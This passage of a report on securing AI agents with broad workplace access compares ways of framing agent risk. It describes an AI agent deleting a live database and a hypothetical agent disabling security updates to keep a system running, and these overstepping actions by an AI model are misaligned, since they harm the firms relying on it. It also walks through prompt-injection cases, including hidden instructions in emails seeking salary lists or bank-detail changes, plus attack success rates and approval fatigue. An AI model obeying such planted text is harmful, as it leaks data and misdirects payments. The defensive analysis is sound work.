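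The main reply is that ordinary software does not choose its own sequence of actions. Christodorescu and colleagues compare an agent with a phone app. A developer builds the app for a fixed set of tasks, so a reviewer can read its code and check whether the app needs the permissions it requests. An agent has no such code to read, because it effectively writes a new program for each request. It may also have good reasons to change its task halfway through. If a user asks for a summary of one entry in a project tracker and that entry depends on another, a helpful agent might summarise both.

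Martin and Mercer add in RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* that nobody can explain an AI system's behaviour directly from its code, and that people's behaviour is similarly hard to explain. According to Rasmussen, Instacart's security chief agrees that agents may be software but argues that firms can't secure them like software.

These replies show that testing an agent is harder than testing a payroll program, but not that methods designed for people would work better. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a growing body of work that draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Because nobody can guarantee what the model will do, designers treat it as an untrusted part and surround it with fixed checks that do not depend on its judgement.

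### Treating it as an untrusted reader

An organisation trusts an insider by definition, and critics argue that this is too much trust for a model that any stranger can influence by sending it text. *APPA* (2026), a design for controlling agents, classifies the model as "strictly policy-untrusted". The model can propose any action, but separate software decides whether to allow it, and nothing the model writes can create a permission.

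David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. If a firm would not let a stranger open the payroll, it should not let a model open it while the model is reading the stranger's email.

If the model reads text from several people, it keeps only the permissions that all of them share with the user:

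remaining permissions = user's ∩ first author's ∩ second author's ∩ …

The symbol ∩ means "only what both have", so a message from a trainee would limit a director's assistant to what the trainee and the director can both do.

The principle is much older than language models. *ClawMMU* (2026) traces it to a policy that Biba described in 1977, under which anything that reads untrusted data becomes untrusted itself. Computer scientists call this a "low-water-mark" policy because a program's trust level falls to that of the least trusted data it has read.

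### A stranger's email and the payroll

Suppose the head of human resources has an AI assistant that can read her mail, look up and change salaries, and send messages in her name. A stranger emails her, claiming to be a former employee who is owed holiday pay. The email contains a hidden instruction to reply with the full salary list. She asks the assistant to deal with her morning mail.

The assistant begins with all her permissions. When it opens the stranger's email, it can no longer access the payroll or send messages in her name, because the stranger can do neither. The model may still try to follow the hidden instruction, but the payroll system rejects the request. This happens regardless of the assistant's good behaviour over the previous year or its skill at spotting malicious text. If the claim looks genuine, she can start a new conversation that doesn't contain the email and ask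 what the former employee is owed.

If the assistant had looked up some salaries before it opened the email, withdrawing its payroll access would not remove them from the text in front of the model. A stranger is allowed to visit websites, so an assistant with a stranger's permissions might still be able to put a salary into a web address, as Copilot did with confidential data in EchoLeak. The firm therefore also has to clear the conversation before the assistant opens outside mail, or block every way of sending data out.

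Memory creates a similar gap, because the assistant might save a note about the stranger's claim and later read it with full permissions. *ClawMMU* closes this gap by giving each note the lowest authority found among its sources. Only the memory's owner can raise that authority.

A firm that takes the insider view might test the assistant thoroughly, give it payroll access and watch how it uses that access. On the untrusted-reader view, the firm instead decides in each conversation whether to allow that access, based on what the assistant has read.

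### What the rule costs

Applied strictly, the rule would stop such assistants from doing much of what they are for. Suppose outsiders wrote a tenth of the passages in a firm's search index, and the assistant retrieves ten passages for each answer. If each passage is equally likely to come from an outsider, the chance of retrieving at least one outsider's passage is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. The assistant would therefore end up with a stranger's permissions for about two answers in three, often because of a passage that had little to do with the question.

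Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen have an even harder time, because one screen can show the firm's own menus next to a stranger's message. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) concludes that treating the whole screen as untrusted would "make the agent useless". Some systems are even stricter. In an example from *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a program gets an error when it tries to show the user data it fetched from an untrusted website.

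One way to recover some usefulness is to split the work between two models, an idea that *Language-Based Agent Control* credits to Willison. One model reads the stranger's email but has no tools, while a second model has tools but never sees the email. In the payroll example, the reading model could pass on only an employee number and the words "holiday pay claim". *Language-Based Agent Control* proposes a more flexible version, in which the reading model may use tools but faces restrictions once it has read untrusted data.

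Meta has published a looser rule, the "Agents Rule of Two". Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. Under this rule, the assistant could read the stranger's email and the payroll together, provided it could not send or change anything. The head of human resources would get her answer in one conversation, and the salary list would stay inside the firm. But the rule protects less well against bad advice than against theft, because the email could still make the assistant tell her that the firm owes £4,000 when it owes £400.

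### Treating it as the user's delegate

Supporters of delegated access say the assistant can do only what its user could, so a firm that treats it as a new insider is counting the same access twice. If an analyst's assistant finds the salary spreadsheet, they blame whoever left it in a shared folder. In a headline about Copilot, Petri bluntly blamed the customer's permissions.

The firm therefore spends money on people's permissions before it spends any on supervising the AI. It might delay the assistant for three months while staff clear up old folders. Unlike monitoring the assistant, that work would also protect the firm against a curious employee or a stolen password.

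Delegated access also prevents some serious design mistakes. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. An assistant that borrowed each user's permissions could do neither.

This view is weak because users don't find or do everything their permissions allow. The analyst could always have opened the salary spreadsheet, but she would probably never have found it without the assistant. She could also have sent the firm's contracts to a stranger, but she had no wish to, and a manipulated assistant may send them using her access. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) points out that agents by default have full access to all their tools and data, even when an attacker may be controlling them. The permission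 check establishes only whose access the assistant is using, so it does not show whether the assistant is acting for her or for an attacker.

Users can also give an AI agent more access than anyone intended. Huntress reports finding one such agent, OpenClaw, in customers' Microsoft systems with permissions like an administrator's, including the ability to change the staff directory, alter how people log in and grant access on other users' behalf. In many cases, a single employee had connected the agent to a mailbox or calendar with one click, and nobody had reviewed what that allowed. Huntress sells a product that finds such agents and doesn't say how many it found, so its account shows that this happens but not how often.

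Delegation can also make it harder to establish who did something. WorkOS argues that accountability is least clear when an agent uses a person's identity in systems that the person isn't watching. If the agent deletes a folder overnight and the log shows only the employee's name, nobody can tell from the log whether she asked for the deletion. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving each agent its own identity and keys. A firm can combine this with delegated access if its systems check the user's permissions but record both the user's name and the agent's.

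### Treating it as a supplier

Most firms do not build the model behind their assistant, and many of the connectors also come from other companies. Under the insider view, a firm has to vet and supervise something it can't inspect and another company can change overnight. On the supplier view, the firm should manage the system as it manages a payroll bureau, through a contract and checks before purchase. In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, Spinellis similarly compares delegating to an AI agent with outsourcing. Huntress prefers the insider view but still tells firms to treat every model and plug-in "like an unvetted vendor".

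On this view, the firm can deter the supplier, which fears losing customers and can pay compensation, even though the threat of dismissal does not deter the model. The firm can use the contract to make the supplier warn it of model changes, let it test them and report breaches promptly. It may also choose a different product, an option the insider comparison rarely covers because it starts from a system the firm has already let in.

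Compensation has limits, however. If a firm pays £200,000 a year for its assistant and the contract limits claims to one year's fees, the firm can recover at most 1 per cent of a £20m loss from a compromise.

Few suppliers act inside as many of a customer's systems at once as a broad-access AI assistant does. A payroll bureau handles salaries and a law firm handles contracts, but the assistant may handle both, as well as email. SolarWinds and Salesloft were exceptions, and their customers' experience suggests that ordinary vendor checks are poorly suited to this kind of access. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Agents as Both Third-Party Risk and Insider Threat* describes agents from vendors as having an external supplier's origins but an insider's privileges.

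Suppliers' agents can also bring in other agents faster than a purchasing department can review them. In one of Palo Alto Networks' hypothetical examples, a finance agent connects to an outside pricing service. That service starts its own agent, which works inside the firm with the finance agent's credentials. The firm may have checked the pricing company a year earlier, when it sold only price data.

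In another hypothetical example from the Five Eyes agencies, a firm adds an outside scheduling tool to its customer support agent without reviewing the tool's permissions. An attacker compromises the tool, uses approvals that the agent stored at start-up, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. A vendor check might have kept out the weak tool, but no contract would have fixed the mistakes of the firm's own engineers, who chose to store the approvals and leave the agents poorly separated.

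### Five views of three failures

Lilli, EchoLeak and the deletion of a database by Replit's agent are useful test cases because engineers know roughly what was missing in each. Lilli lacked basic protections, Copilot lacked a barrier between outside text and internal files, and Replit lacked a separate development database.

| View | Lilli | EchoLeak | Deleted database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | No: it looks at how the trusted system behaves, not at unlocked entry points | Partly: it suggests watching for data that leaves the firm | Yes: it limits access and requires a second approval for deletions |
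| Software | Yes: routine security tests cover logins and SQL injection | Partly: tests could find the gaps in Microsoft's filters | Yes: engineers routinely separate development from live data |
| Untrusted reader | No: the attack did not need to mislead the model | Yes: the email's author had no right to the files | No: the problem was not a stranger's text |
| Delegate | Partly: a request without a login has no user to borrow permissions from | No: the employee had permission to read the files | No: the owner had permission to delete the data |
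| Supplier | No: the flaw was in McKinsey's own system | Partly: only Microsoft could repair it | Partly: a buyer could have asked whether the agent could reach live data |

The software view works best here because it leads directly to the missing control in two cases and to part of it in the third. In the Lilli case, staff running an insider programme might have studied the assistant's answers for months without noticing that part of the system required no login. The delegate view would have prompted the right question about logins, but a logged-in user could still have exploited the SQL injection.

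Only the untrusted-reader view addresses the cause of EchoLeak. Software testing could have closed the gaps that Aim Labs used, but an attacker might have used another gap in the next email. Monitoring for an insider would have had few signs to detect, since the data left in a web request that looked like a picture loading.

That view doesn't help with the deleted database, because the privilege-lowering rule addresses only prompt injection, which Willison treats as a separate safety problem from accidental damage. The insider and software views both lead to good remedies, for different reasons. An insider programme would have required a second person's approval, which the Australian Signals Directorate also recommends before an agent deletes critical records. An engineer would have kept the agent away from the live database, as Replit later did.

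Three well-known cases are a small test, and it is easier to name a missing control after the event. Other cases would favour other views. The insider view works well in the forged invoice example because it leads to separation of duties, the control that stops the fraud. The Salesloft Drift theft favours the supplier view, which would have led customers to ask what tokens Salesloft held and how quickly they could cancel them.

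A firm can use several of these views at once, as they conflict mainly over whether an agent can earn more access. An employer usually gives a reliable employee more responsibility, and the Five Eyes agencies similarly suggest expanding an agent's access in stages as evaluations show that it works well. Under the untrusted-reader view, an assistant that reads outside text can't earn more access this way, because a year of correct answers to ordinary mail is little evidence of how it would handle an email that an attacker has spent a week perfecting. A good track record is much better evidence for an agent that sees only order numbers and delivery records from the firm's own systems, so the case for giving that agent more responsibility is stronger.

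## How far can access be narrowed before the system loses its use?

Broad access makes an AI system both useful and dangerous, because the system can reach so many of an organisation's files and services. Disconnecting it would make it safe, but it could then no longer do even simple tasks such as finding an email. Permissions differ in how much danger and how much usefulness they add, so how much usefulness is lost by narrowing access depends on which permissions the organisation removes.

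### The strictest official advice

In the strictest official advice, issued in May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners tell organisations never to give an agent "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out much of what companies buy agents to do, such as reading a finance director's mail, which involves sensitive data, or paying suppliers, which is not low-risk.

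The agencies group the dangers into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs, or when an attacker steals its identity.
- Design and configuration risks arise from poor set-up, such as checking an agent's permissions once at start-up instead of at every request.
- Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. An agent told to keep a system running might turn off security updates because they require a restart.
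- Structural risks arise when connected agents pass on each other's errors, for example when one agent invents a fact and the next treats it as true.
- Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to a decision, such as approving a payment, and nobody can tell which of them caused a mistake.

Several of these combine in the agencies' hypothetical example of a procurement agent that an attacker exploits through one minor tool. The firm had given the agent broad access to reduce friction and had reviewed its permissions only when it went live. Other agents had since come to accept its output without checking it.

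The agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks is not absolute. It applies until security practices, tests and standards mature. The agencies also explain how to supervise agents that take high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if every organisation followed the advice. They do not estimate how much benefit an organisation gives up by limiting agents in this way.

### What broad access is worth

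Most evidence of the benefit comes from companies that built or sell the systems. McKinsey says Lilli saves its staff up to 30 per cent of the time they spend searching for and synthesising knowledge. That figure is based on staff's own reports, and a consultant who spends ten hours a week on such work would save three hours at most.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), business customers who let its coding agent work without asking permission for each action submit about 25 per cent more code changes. Those customers chose the setting, so they may already have differed from other customers, and more code changes don't necessarily mean better software.

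The two benefits depend on different permissions. McKinsey's staff save time because Lilli can read, so a firm could probably keep most of that saving without letting its assistant send, pay or delete anything. Anthropic's customers gain because the agent can make changes while nobody is watching, so a firm that removed that power would lose the benefit.

### Why nobody can list the permissions in advance

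Least privilege is hard to apply to an agent because the agent's task changes with every request. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson et al.) gives an example from GitHub. One common type of access token lets a coding assistant use about 40 tools in every repository its user can open, and 16 of those tools can make changes. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools. A narrower token would be safer, but the user might next ask the assistant to fix a broken program, which requires write permission.

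Widening access partway through a conversation is also risky. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that by then the agent may have read text from outsiders, which could influence any judgement about what access it needs next. Clearing the conversation avoids this, but the agent then forgets what it has learned. They call for ways to work out permissions safely from a mixture of trusted and untrusted text, which they regard as an open research problem.

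### One request with every permission

Suppose an office manager tells an agent, "Summarise this supplier's emails and pay the invoice." The agent has no restrictions, so it can read her whole mailbox, open the firm's documents, edit the list of suppliers, send messages and make payments. It reads twelve emails, finds an invoice for £8,400 and pays it without taking any more of the manager's time.

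Now suppose a criminal has taken over the supplier's mailbox and sent one of the twelve emails. That email contains a hidden instruction to change the supplier's bank details and forward the firm's contracts. The agent has permission to do both, so the only remaining protection is the model's judgement.

Recent tests have produced conflicting results on how much protection that offers. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models with 500 attacks each, using instructions crafted to make agents misuse their tools. When the agents chose each step as they went along, an average of 90.55 per cent of the attacks succeeded. The more capable models tended to do worse because they were better at following complicated instructions.

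Anthropic reports a much better result for newer models. It commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 attacks ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running with an automatic safety check. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a comparable check, 5.83 per cent succeeded. Without the check, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded 0.09 per cent of the time on average, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves.

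This is real progress, but Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to the models it tested. Nasr and colleagues showed that adapting attacks can make them much more effective, so a firm that receives thousands of emails a week would be unwise to rely on the model alone to resist them.

### Permissions for one task at a time

Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes choosing an agent's permissions after the user makes a request but before the agent starts work. The agent receives a permission only if it passes all of these checks:

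1. The user's department may hold it. A legal department's agent, for instance, might never get direct access to the database.
2. A separate AI model, which reads only the request and the name of the department, predicts that the task needs it.
3. It does not complete a banned combination, such as reading the customer database and sending email outside the firm.

The agent cannot argue for more access, because it never communicates with the model that makes the prediction. An attacker who can influence the wording of the request might still mislead that model, but the department's limit and the banned combinations would restrict the damage.

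Noyan has not yet tested the whole system. The published results cover 600 invented requests at an invented company. For each request, a language model listed which of 15 permissions were needed. Noyan checked 60 of the lists. The model granted 0.2 per cent of the permissions it should have withheld and withheld 4.4 per cent of those it should have granted.

These error rates are low, but one missing permission can stall a whole task. The rates are consistent with one unnecessary permission and about seven missing ones across the 60 requests. If each missing permission affected a different request, about 12 per cent of the tasks would stall. The rates also somewhat understate the model's errors, because Noyan was the only reviewer and settled the disagreements after reading the model's reasons. Before the disagreements were settled, the rates were 1.3 and 8.1 per cent.

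The limits for each department were also too narrow at first. Noyan derived them from the company's written policy, then found 46 cases where a plausible request needed a permission the department lacked. The finance department, for example, had no access to the task-tracking system. In a real firm, employees would have discovered these gaps when their work stopped. Widening some limits and clarifying the policy reduced the 46 cases to three.

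A firm can look for such gaps before it enforces any restrictions. In what Noyan calls observe-only mode, the agent keeps all its department's permissions while the software records each action it would have blocked. After a month, the firm would have a list of the work that enforcement would disrupt, though the agent would remain as dangerous as before during that time.

Setting an agent's permissions at the start of a task works poorly when the task grows. An agent investigating a fault may begin with a written report, then find that it needs to read the source code, and then to run it. The office manager's agent might similarly need more access if it discovers that the warehouse disputes the delivery. The firm must either let such tasks fail or grant extra permissions in advance in case the agent needs them.

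### Borrowed permissions

Parkinson and colleagues deal with growing tasks by starting the agent with a small set of permissions and letting it request others within limits its owner has set. Each added permission expires automatically. Permission to read might last 60 minutes and permission to write 20.

Borrowing also uses up a budget, which refills over time. Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests:

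cost per minute = total power of the borrowed permissions ÷ (1 − share of a banned combination already present)

Reading has a power of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The banned combination is outside text, sensitive data and the ability to change something or communicate externally. If one of these is present, the agent uses its budget at 1 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 1.5 times the basic rate, and if two are present, at three times the basic rate. Software refuses any request that would complete the set, however much budget remains.

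Suppose an agent has to repair a program in a public repository, where it has already read comments from outsiders. The charge for borrowing permission to read the code is 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Adding permission to write raises the charge to (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute, because publishing changes adds another part of the banned combination. In Parkinson and colleagues' simulation, an agent that reads first, borrows write access for six minutes and then returns everything uses 93 units. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would use 240.

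In a second simulation, the agent receives a hidden instruction to collect private code and publish it. It gains access to eight private repositories before its budget runs out. It fails to publish anything because the combination of permissions it would need is banned, which would have stopped it whatever the budget. The budget alone is much weaker protection, since an agent can copy a secret within seconds of borrowing permission to read it.

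The simulation used figures that Parkinson and colleagues chose to illustrate the idea, so it doesn't measure security or lost function. Nobody knows whether real models would economise when they see the prices. The ban also prevents an agent from publishing code in a session once it has read both outside text and private code, even if its user has a good reason to ask.

Training a model to use less access could reduce the need for such controls. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model on 1,500 tasks and tested it on 500 others. Training raised the share of test runs in which the model completed the task safely from 64.36 to 98.48 per cent, and cut errors involving excess authority from 4.56 to 0.79 per cent. Security and usefulness improved together, probably because the untrained model was poor at both.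 The figures come from one training run that Tu and Tu selected. At the trained model's error rate, an agent handling 1,000 tasks a day would still make about eight errors involving excess authority each day.

### Keeping an email from choosing the next step

Another approach lets the agent read outside text but prevents that text from controlling what the agent does. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) says that untrusted text must be unable to trigger any harmful action once an agent has read it. The paper concludes that general-purpose agents are unlikely to meet this standard with current models, so developers should build agents for narrower jobs.

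CaMeL and FIDES, two designs that Christodorescu and colleagues describe, apply this idea by making the agent write a program before it acts. For the office manager's request, the program might say:

1. Fetch this supplier's emails.
2. Summarise them and extract the invoice number.
3. Look up the matching order and the supplier's bank account in the firm's records.
4. Pay the order's value to that account.

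Other software then checks whether the program's steps match the request and where each piece of information will go. If that software also holds the agent to the program, a hidden instruction in an email can't add a step that forwards the contracts, or supply the bank account, which the program takes from the firm's records. The instruction can still corrupt the summary or the invoice number.

This works only if the software enforces the plan. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* also tested agents that wrote a plan and used it only as guidance. Attacks on them still succeeded 79.05 per cent of the time, about 11 percentage points less than attacks on agents without a plan.

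A fixed plan prevents useful changes as well as harmful ones. If the supplier writes that a corrected invoice is on its website, a person would download it, but the agent would have to stop and ask. The design also needs tools with clearly defined effects, such as "pay supplier". An agent that works by clicking on a screen is harder to check, because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen.

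Researchers usually measure these trade-offs on simulated tasks. The evaluation of *AgentCap* (2026), a prototype that checks for a matching permission before each tool call, uses AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, workplace chat and office software, and 949 versions that include an attack. Researchers count how often the agent completes the user's task and how often the attack succeeds. Each failure on an ordinary task lowers the completion rate by about one percentage point, so a small drop could be due to chance. Chance is harder to rule out here because the evaluation ran each test only once per model.

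Prototypes are also hard to compare. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) lists results that several of them report, but the measures differ. For Task Shield, which checks whether each action serves the user's goals, it lists tasks completed during attacks. For AgentSandbox, it also lists tasks completed when there is no attack, which a firm would need to know to estimate how much usefulness it would lose on a normal day.

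### Removing one of three properties

A firm can apply Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) without new software by making sure no session combines outside text, private data and the power to act. If a task needs all three, the rule requires human supervision or another reliable way to check the agent's actions.

Meta illustrates the choices with an invented email assistant that a spam message tries to turn against its user:

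- The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders. This wouldn't help the office manager, because the criminal is writing from her supplier's real mailbox.
- It could work without access to private data, but then it couldn't look up the order.
- It could read everything but send messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. A similar check on payments would suit the office manager best.

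An agent can also change its combination during a session. For example, it might research a topic on the web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens the firm's internal files. The order matters because anything it sends after opening those files could contain private data.

The rule treats a harmless calendar entry and a £1m payment as the same kind of change, so a firm still has to judge how serious each action is. Meta also says the rule does not protect against ordinary mistakes or excessive permissions, and a design that follows it can fail if a user approves a warning without thinking.

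### How approvers tire

Anthropic's data suggest that such failures are common. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of its permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment.

In one experiment, a research company hired 1,053 testers for what they believed was a coding study. During each session, the company replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session, but about 5 per cent among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests.

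Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic published the experiment to justify making that check the default in its product, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at stake, so employees protecting their firm's data might be more careful. That objection applies less to the decline during a session, although testers who saw many requests may have differed from the rest in other ways.

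Requiring approval from both the testers and the automatic check would have blocked 943 of the 1,053 commands, only six more than the automatic check alone.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it shows them, compared with 3 per cent of its requests to take a single action. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than safety concerns, but they show that users read the plans. A firm might therefore get better supervision by asking for approval once for a whole payment than ten times for the steps leading to it.

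Frequent permission requests also lead people to turn off the protection. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of Claude Code users had switched off the permission checks at some point or told the agent to stop asking about commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. A restriction that staff routinely bypass takes up their time without making the firm much safer.

### The same request with restrictions

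A firm could combine several of these methods for the office manager. One session would read the emails and pass on only an invoice number. A second session would prepare the payment without ever seeing the emails.

| Step | Unrestricted agent | Restricted agent | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the emails | Can open the whole mailbox and send messages | Can open this supplier's emails from the past 90 days and send nothing | The summary misses a colleague's email about an agreed discount |
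| Find the payment details | Takes the amount and bank account from the emails | Takes both from the firm's own records | The agent stops if the supplier really has changed banks |
| Pay | Can pay any amount to any account | Can make one payment, within ten minutes, after the manager confirms the details | The manager spends 30 seconds checking, and a legitimate delivery charge may need separate approval |
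| Finish | Keeps every permission | Loses access to the mail and payment systems | A follow-up question needs a new request |

The hidden instruction can no longer change the bank details or forward the contracts. It can still make the summary misleading, perhaps by adding a false claim that the supplier has resolved a complaint. It could also substitute the number of another genuine invoice, so that the firm pays that invoice too early.

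The cost in time depends mainly on how often the restrictions force someone to do the work by hand. If f is the share of requests that the restrictions block, c is the time needed to confirm each of the others and m is the time the task takes by hand, then:

share of time saved = (1 − f) × (1 − c ÷ m)

Suppose each request takes ten minutes by hand, or 30 seconds to confirm when the agent handles it. If the restrictions block 15 per cent of requests and people do those by hand, the agent saves 81 per cent of the time. If they block half, it saves 48 per cent. If they block 15 per cent but each confirmation takes five minutes, perhaps because the manager has to phone the supplier, it saves about 43 per cent. The actual saving would be somewhat lower, since people lose time discovering that a request has failed.

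At 20 requests a day, the restrictions in the first of these cases take up about 38 minutes of staff time daily. Over 250 working days at £30 an hour, that costs the firm about £4,800 a year. The restrictions would pay for themselves if they prevented one fraudulent payment of £8,400 every 21 months, even before counting the value of the contracts. For an agent that only books meeting rooms, the same restrictions would probably cost more than they saved.

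### Who can apply these restrictions today?

Usually, no single company controls everything that needs restricting. The developer of an agent can make its software check permissions before every action and limit how quickly the agent acts. The organisation that deploys the agent has to set the limits and decide which actions need fresh approval, because it knows what the agent is supposed to do. It should also avoid running the agent with administrator access to the computer. A cloud platform can supply an isolated environment with restricted access to files and the network. If one company provides the whole product, it should enforce that isolation itself instead of leaving it to customers.

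These divisions can leave gaps. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for organisations that deploy agents, warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is allowed to take there. A cloud platform might confirm the agent's identity while the deployer wrongly assumes that the platform has also checked the payment.

| Restriction | Available to deployers now? | Main difficulty |
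|---|---|---|
| Read-only access, with no way to send data out | Yes, if the product separates these permissions | People must take every action themselves |
| Narrow credentials that expire | Yes, for some services | Someone must configure them for each job |
| Isolated environments | Yes, for some coding agents | Each new capability needs setting up |
| Rule of Two | Yes, as a rule for design and purchasing | The firm must classify every tool correctly |
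| Human approval of a few serious actions | Yes | Attention falls as requests increase |
| Automatic permissions for each task | Research prototypes | Tasks change after they begin |
| Borrowed permissions with a budget | A proposal with an illustrative simulation | Models may ignore the prices |
| Programs that outside text cannot redirect | Research designs | The agent adapts less well to new information |

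The available controls can already be quite precise. GitHub, for instance, can give software credentials that last one hour and cover only named repositories, as Parkinson and colleagues note. The main drawback is the work of setting up and maintaining such limits. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the company's isolated environment as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

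That expense favours starting with jobs that staff repeat often. A firm that pays 5,000 invoices a year can justify spending a day working out exactly what access its invoice agent needs. It can't justify a day for each of the 5,000 different requests that an assistant receives, so until the prototypes mature, that assistant is safer with read-only access and no outbound channel.
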